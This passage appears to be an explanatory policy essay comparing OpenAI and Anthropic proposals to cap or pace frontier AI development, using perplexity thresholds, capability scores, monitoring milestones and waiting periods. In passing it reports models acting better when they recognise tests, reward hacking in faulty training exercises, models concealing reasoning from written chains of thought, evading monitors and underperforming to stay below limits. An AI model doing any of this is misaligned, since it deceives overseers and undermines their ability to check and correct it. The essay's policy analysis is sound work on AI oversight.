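Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki used it because his company relies on it most, though he concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the published curve's shape might partly result from the measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the text sample is small.

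Pachocki's plan begins as a single cap with a condition for lifting it. It becomes a series of thresholds only if the companies agree on a second limit, and he did not ask them to do so before they cross the first. They could therefore reach the monitoring milestone and continue with no further limit in place, much as Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-4 safeguards still unwritten. The companies could prevent this by making agreement on the second limit part of the condition for lifting the first.

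### The two principles, and what they leave open

On 30 November OpenAI published two more general principles from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president. The first is that there should be limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, and that these limits can change as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman think the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models, because this has become harder as models have improved.

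Unlike any condition in the earlier proposals, the limit relative to people would require a developer to stop even if researchers had solved alignment. Altman and Brockman think that something vastly beyond our understanding might also be beyond our control, even if its aims were perfectly good. But log-perplexity has no point on its scale that corresponds to human ability, so it can't show when a model has gone too far beyond people. *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), an opinion column in Infobae, points out that there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

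Neither proposal gives a number for the first limit. Pachocki's could be set just below the level of the best current models, which would stop developers almost immediately, or at 0.68, which would let them enter the window that worries him.

The proof is also undefined. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Pachocki did not specify the milestone or how anyone would measure it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains why this is difficult. The company can't test a model in every situation it might meet, so it relies on proxies, which can mislead. In one OpenAI study, the models that thought most about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite from models that behave well because they know they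 are being watched. Models with better test scores did tend to behave better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing two models. Deciding what score would show that a model is safe enough to justify lifting a limit is much harder.

The proposals also don't name a judge or a penalty. Infobae notes that Altman and Brockman set no deadline and gave government no role. They were more specific in May 2023, when they suggested an annual limit on the most powerful AI and an international body like the one for nuclear energy. Such a body could have decided when to raise the limit and inspected companies that might have crossed it. In the 2026 version, they accept that applying any standard will take some judgement, but they don't say who would make that judgement.

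### Comparing one company's score with another's

Perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-byte passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their token probabilities sum to 20 for each. If one company divides the passage into 25 tokens, its model scores 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. If the other divides it into 20 tokens, its model scores 1.0. Under a shared limit of 0.9, one company would have to stop and the other could go on, although their models were equally good. johnwlambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing a model's vocabulary size alone can lower its perplexity.

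The usual solution is to divide by the length of the text. Both models in the example would then score 0.2 per byte, or about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, recommends this for future comparisons. He also published the first score directly comparable with OpenAI's. The two can be compared because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had its permission to use the same test text. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, roughly similar to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

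Suleyman called this access a special case. Most companies won't give rivals their private code, and a test text that became public could end up in models' training data. An independent body could test every model on a secret collection of text, though it would have to choose a mixture that did not favour any one company's training data. This seems solvable, and Pachocki expects researchers can find fair ways to compare models.

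The scale may be a harder problem. No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because some text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach that floor, Pachocki expects smaller falls in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence. If the floor were 0.5, for example, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27 per cent of the remaining avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.60 to 0.53 would remove 70 per cent. Limits at equal intervals would therefore allow ever larger gains in intelligence as the models became more dangerous.

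A good perplexity score also doesn't mean that a model is right, a point for which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers. A model can give high probabilities to most of a text and still make an important mistake. This objection only slightly weakens Pachocki's case, because he proposes perplexity as a sign that new abilities may be coming, not as a test of accuracy.

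### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published the curve for Anthropic's own models, but argued that perplexity, which he calls loss, has three faults as the basis for a limit.

It misses what happens after pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already warned that governments were basing their rules on pretraining just as companies turned to other methods, such as having models reason for longer before they answer. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's numerical comparison of log-perplexity with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* score, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

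| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3, which were trained to reason at length, scored far above GPT-4o, though after pretraining they were hardly any better at predicting text. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

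This is a serious problem for a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki listed the same weakness in his essay and wanted to use other measurements as well. The two men differ more over how heavily the limit would have to rely on those other measurements. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, a limit on pretraining eventually limits everything the model can do. The 22-point jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows that this point may be a long way off.

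Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. As 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. If the test text were computer code, the developer might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it later. Inspectors might suspect a model that predicted text badly but did well at everything else. But a model given a lot of reinforcement learning for legitimate reasons would look the same, so inspectors would need to see how the company had trained it.

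The third objection is about which kind of training a limit would encourage. If companies could do only so much pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models aims their makers did not intend. A model that earns rewards in a badly designed exercise may learn to chase the reward by any means available. Anthropic has thousands of these exercises, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Its larger models have also done better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour:

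| Model, from smaller to larger | Misalignment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

If more pretraining makes models better behaved, a limit that pushed developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning could make AI less safe. But Kaplan warns that models have also become better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement in behaviour may not be real.

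He would track perplexity alongside a capability score for the finished model, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. thezvi had earlier complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability tests without naming a concrete alternative, and this reply added specific measures to the discussion.

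His measures have weaknesses too. A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining and stop when the model reaches the limit, but a capability score has the usual drawbacks of testing a finished model. A company that wanted to stay below a limit could also put less effort into getting good results. The abilities that matter most here are the ones models need for AI research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

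On the monitoring milestone, Kaplan agrees that better-pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and disclosed that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Still, he thinks separate monitoring models can help catch specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as tampering with a test, if they improve in proportion to the models they watch. If he is right, developers have to renew their monitoring at each level, and reaching a milestone once would not justify going much further.

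### Amodei's speed limits

Dario Amodei, Kaplan's colleague, wants to limit how fast AI improves itself as well as how capable it becomes. In September 2026 he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry set the pace together, and that the United States try to coordinate with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

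Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him the same day. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed that month. Amodei writes that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his plan for evaluators. Altman has described it as an agreement between the companies to establish safety standards and best practices. Going by Altman's description, the accord gave companies a reason to discuss shared limits but did not set one. He suggested perplexity as a subject for that discussion.

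In November Amodei turned his plan into five principles for a law that would cover only frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest summary:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and not only when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
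- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do at banks.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set capability thresholds, and could block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period is Amodei's "speed limit". He accepts that AI helps with AI research but wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Companies could use the new model for safety work during the wait. Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic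 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period.

A simple model shows what a wait does. If each generation of AI takes *D* days to develop, and developers start on the next only after a wait of *W* days, then:

generations per year = 365 ÷ (*D* + *W*)

| Time to develop a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
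| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The wait has little effect while people do most of the research and progress is fairly slow. It has the most effect if AI cuts development time to days, which is when Amodei most wants a limit. The model's estimate of the effect is too high, because staff and older AI systems would keep working during the wait. The model also counts generations but not how much each one improves, and companies that could make fewer models might improve each one more.

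Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level once self-improvement took off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days. On the same assumption, Amodei's proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, which is much more useful but still far less than the decades some treaty supporters expect to need.

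Set side by side, the proposals differ in how much they leave undecided:

| Proposal | What it limits | What lets a developer go further | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Pace of development, if rivals agree | Not specified | Not specified |
| Pachocki | Perplexity and other measures, with no values yet | A monitoring milestone | Not specified |
| Altman and Brockman | Ability relative to people | Sufficient safeguards, starting with monitoring | Not specified |
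| Amodei's wait | Use of new models in capability research | 60 to 90 days pass | The law, with an agency able to extend the wait |
| Amodei's thresholds | Capability, with no values yet | Matching improvements in safety | An agency |

### Whether a speed limit avoids the problem of lifting a cap

A limit on the speed of AI development never has to end on a particular day. Developers keep building slightly stronger models, people learn from each one, and commercial pressure doesn't all fall on a single decision. If regulators find they have misjudged the danger, they can adjust the permitted rate.

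But unused progress in chips and algorithms can still build up under a speed limit. In the earlier two-year example, effective compute would normally grow 225-fold. If the limit held models to half that growth on a logarithmic scale, they would gain 15-fold and leave another 15-fold unused. After four years, the unused part would be 225-fold, as much as after a two-year cap with no slowdown in chips or research. If a government repealed the limit then, it would release all of that at once. A speed limit avoids a sudden jump only if it stays in force or governments relax it gradually.

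A speed limit also has no stopping point. It might delay a dangerous model from 2028 to 2030, for example, whether or not anyone is ready for it by then. The delay helps only if safety research gains on capability in the meantime, and a speed limit includes no check that it has. Amodei seems to recognise this, since his capability thresholds would stop a developer whose safeguards had not kept up. Someone would again have to decide what proof is good enough, though each decision would cover only development up to the next threshold.

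Nobody knows what the right speed would be either. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, believes that keeping human control will require a cap on the rate of progress, but thezvi reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to a pause.

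A waiting period partly avoids this problem because elapsed time is easy to check. Inspectors need to know only when the company finished training a model and what it has used the model for since, not how capable the model is. Companies could still argue that a model didn't advance the frontier or that training had not really finished, and they could relabel their research. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and is therefore exempt. Westover and Sheffield want their definition of capability research to keep slowing progress even after companies have adjusted their work to avoid it. An evaluator inside the company could apply a rule like that far better than someone who sees only what the company publishes.

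### Who should set the pace

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they would lose business by slowing down alone, but not necessarily by slowing down together. Infobae's columnist takes this as a reason to ask who benefits. OpenAI's annual revenue had reportedly stalled at around $50 billion, with about $710 billion due over several years on four of its computing contracts. A company in that position might welcome a slower race. That possible motive is a reason not to let the same companies choose both the limit and the evidence for raising it, though it doesn't make the danger any less real.

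Six days after Amodei's September essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for agreeing to a slowdown that would hold back improvements to the products they paid for. Whatever the outcome, companies that privately agree to compete less risk this kind of lawsuit, even when their reasons are good. A law that required the limit would give them a much better defence. Amodei also wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

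Companies can influence a law too. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models. By contrast, Amodei wrote in November that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed, and that following the rules should not protect companies from being sued.

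Other critics think Amodei wants too little, regardless of who enforces it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead. Under his plan, one side would stop first to persuade the other, the reverse of Anthropic's June offer.

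Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China said the proposal came from a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for export controls made that response more likely, since he was asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind. Even so, the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help verify an agreement if the two countries ever reached one.

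Amodei thinks that without an agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. ChinaTalk puts that lead at six or seven months. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, a lead of six and a half months would last 13 months. It would probably last longer, because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and would have less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind, and concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without necessarily losing its lead.

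American officials may not find that reassuring. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could safely slow down. None had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. If officials do think this way, they would still consider it too early to slow down even if American companies doubled their lead.
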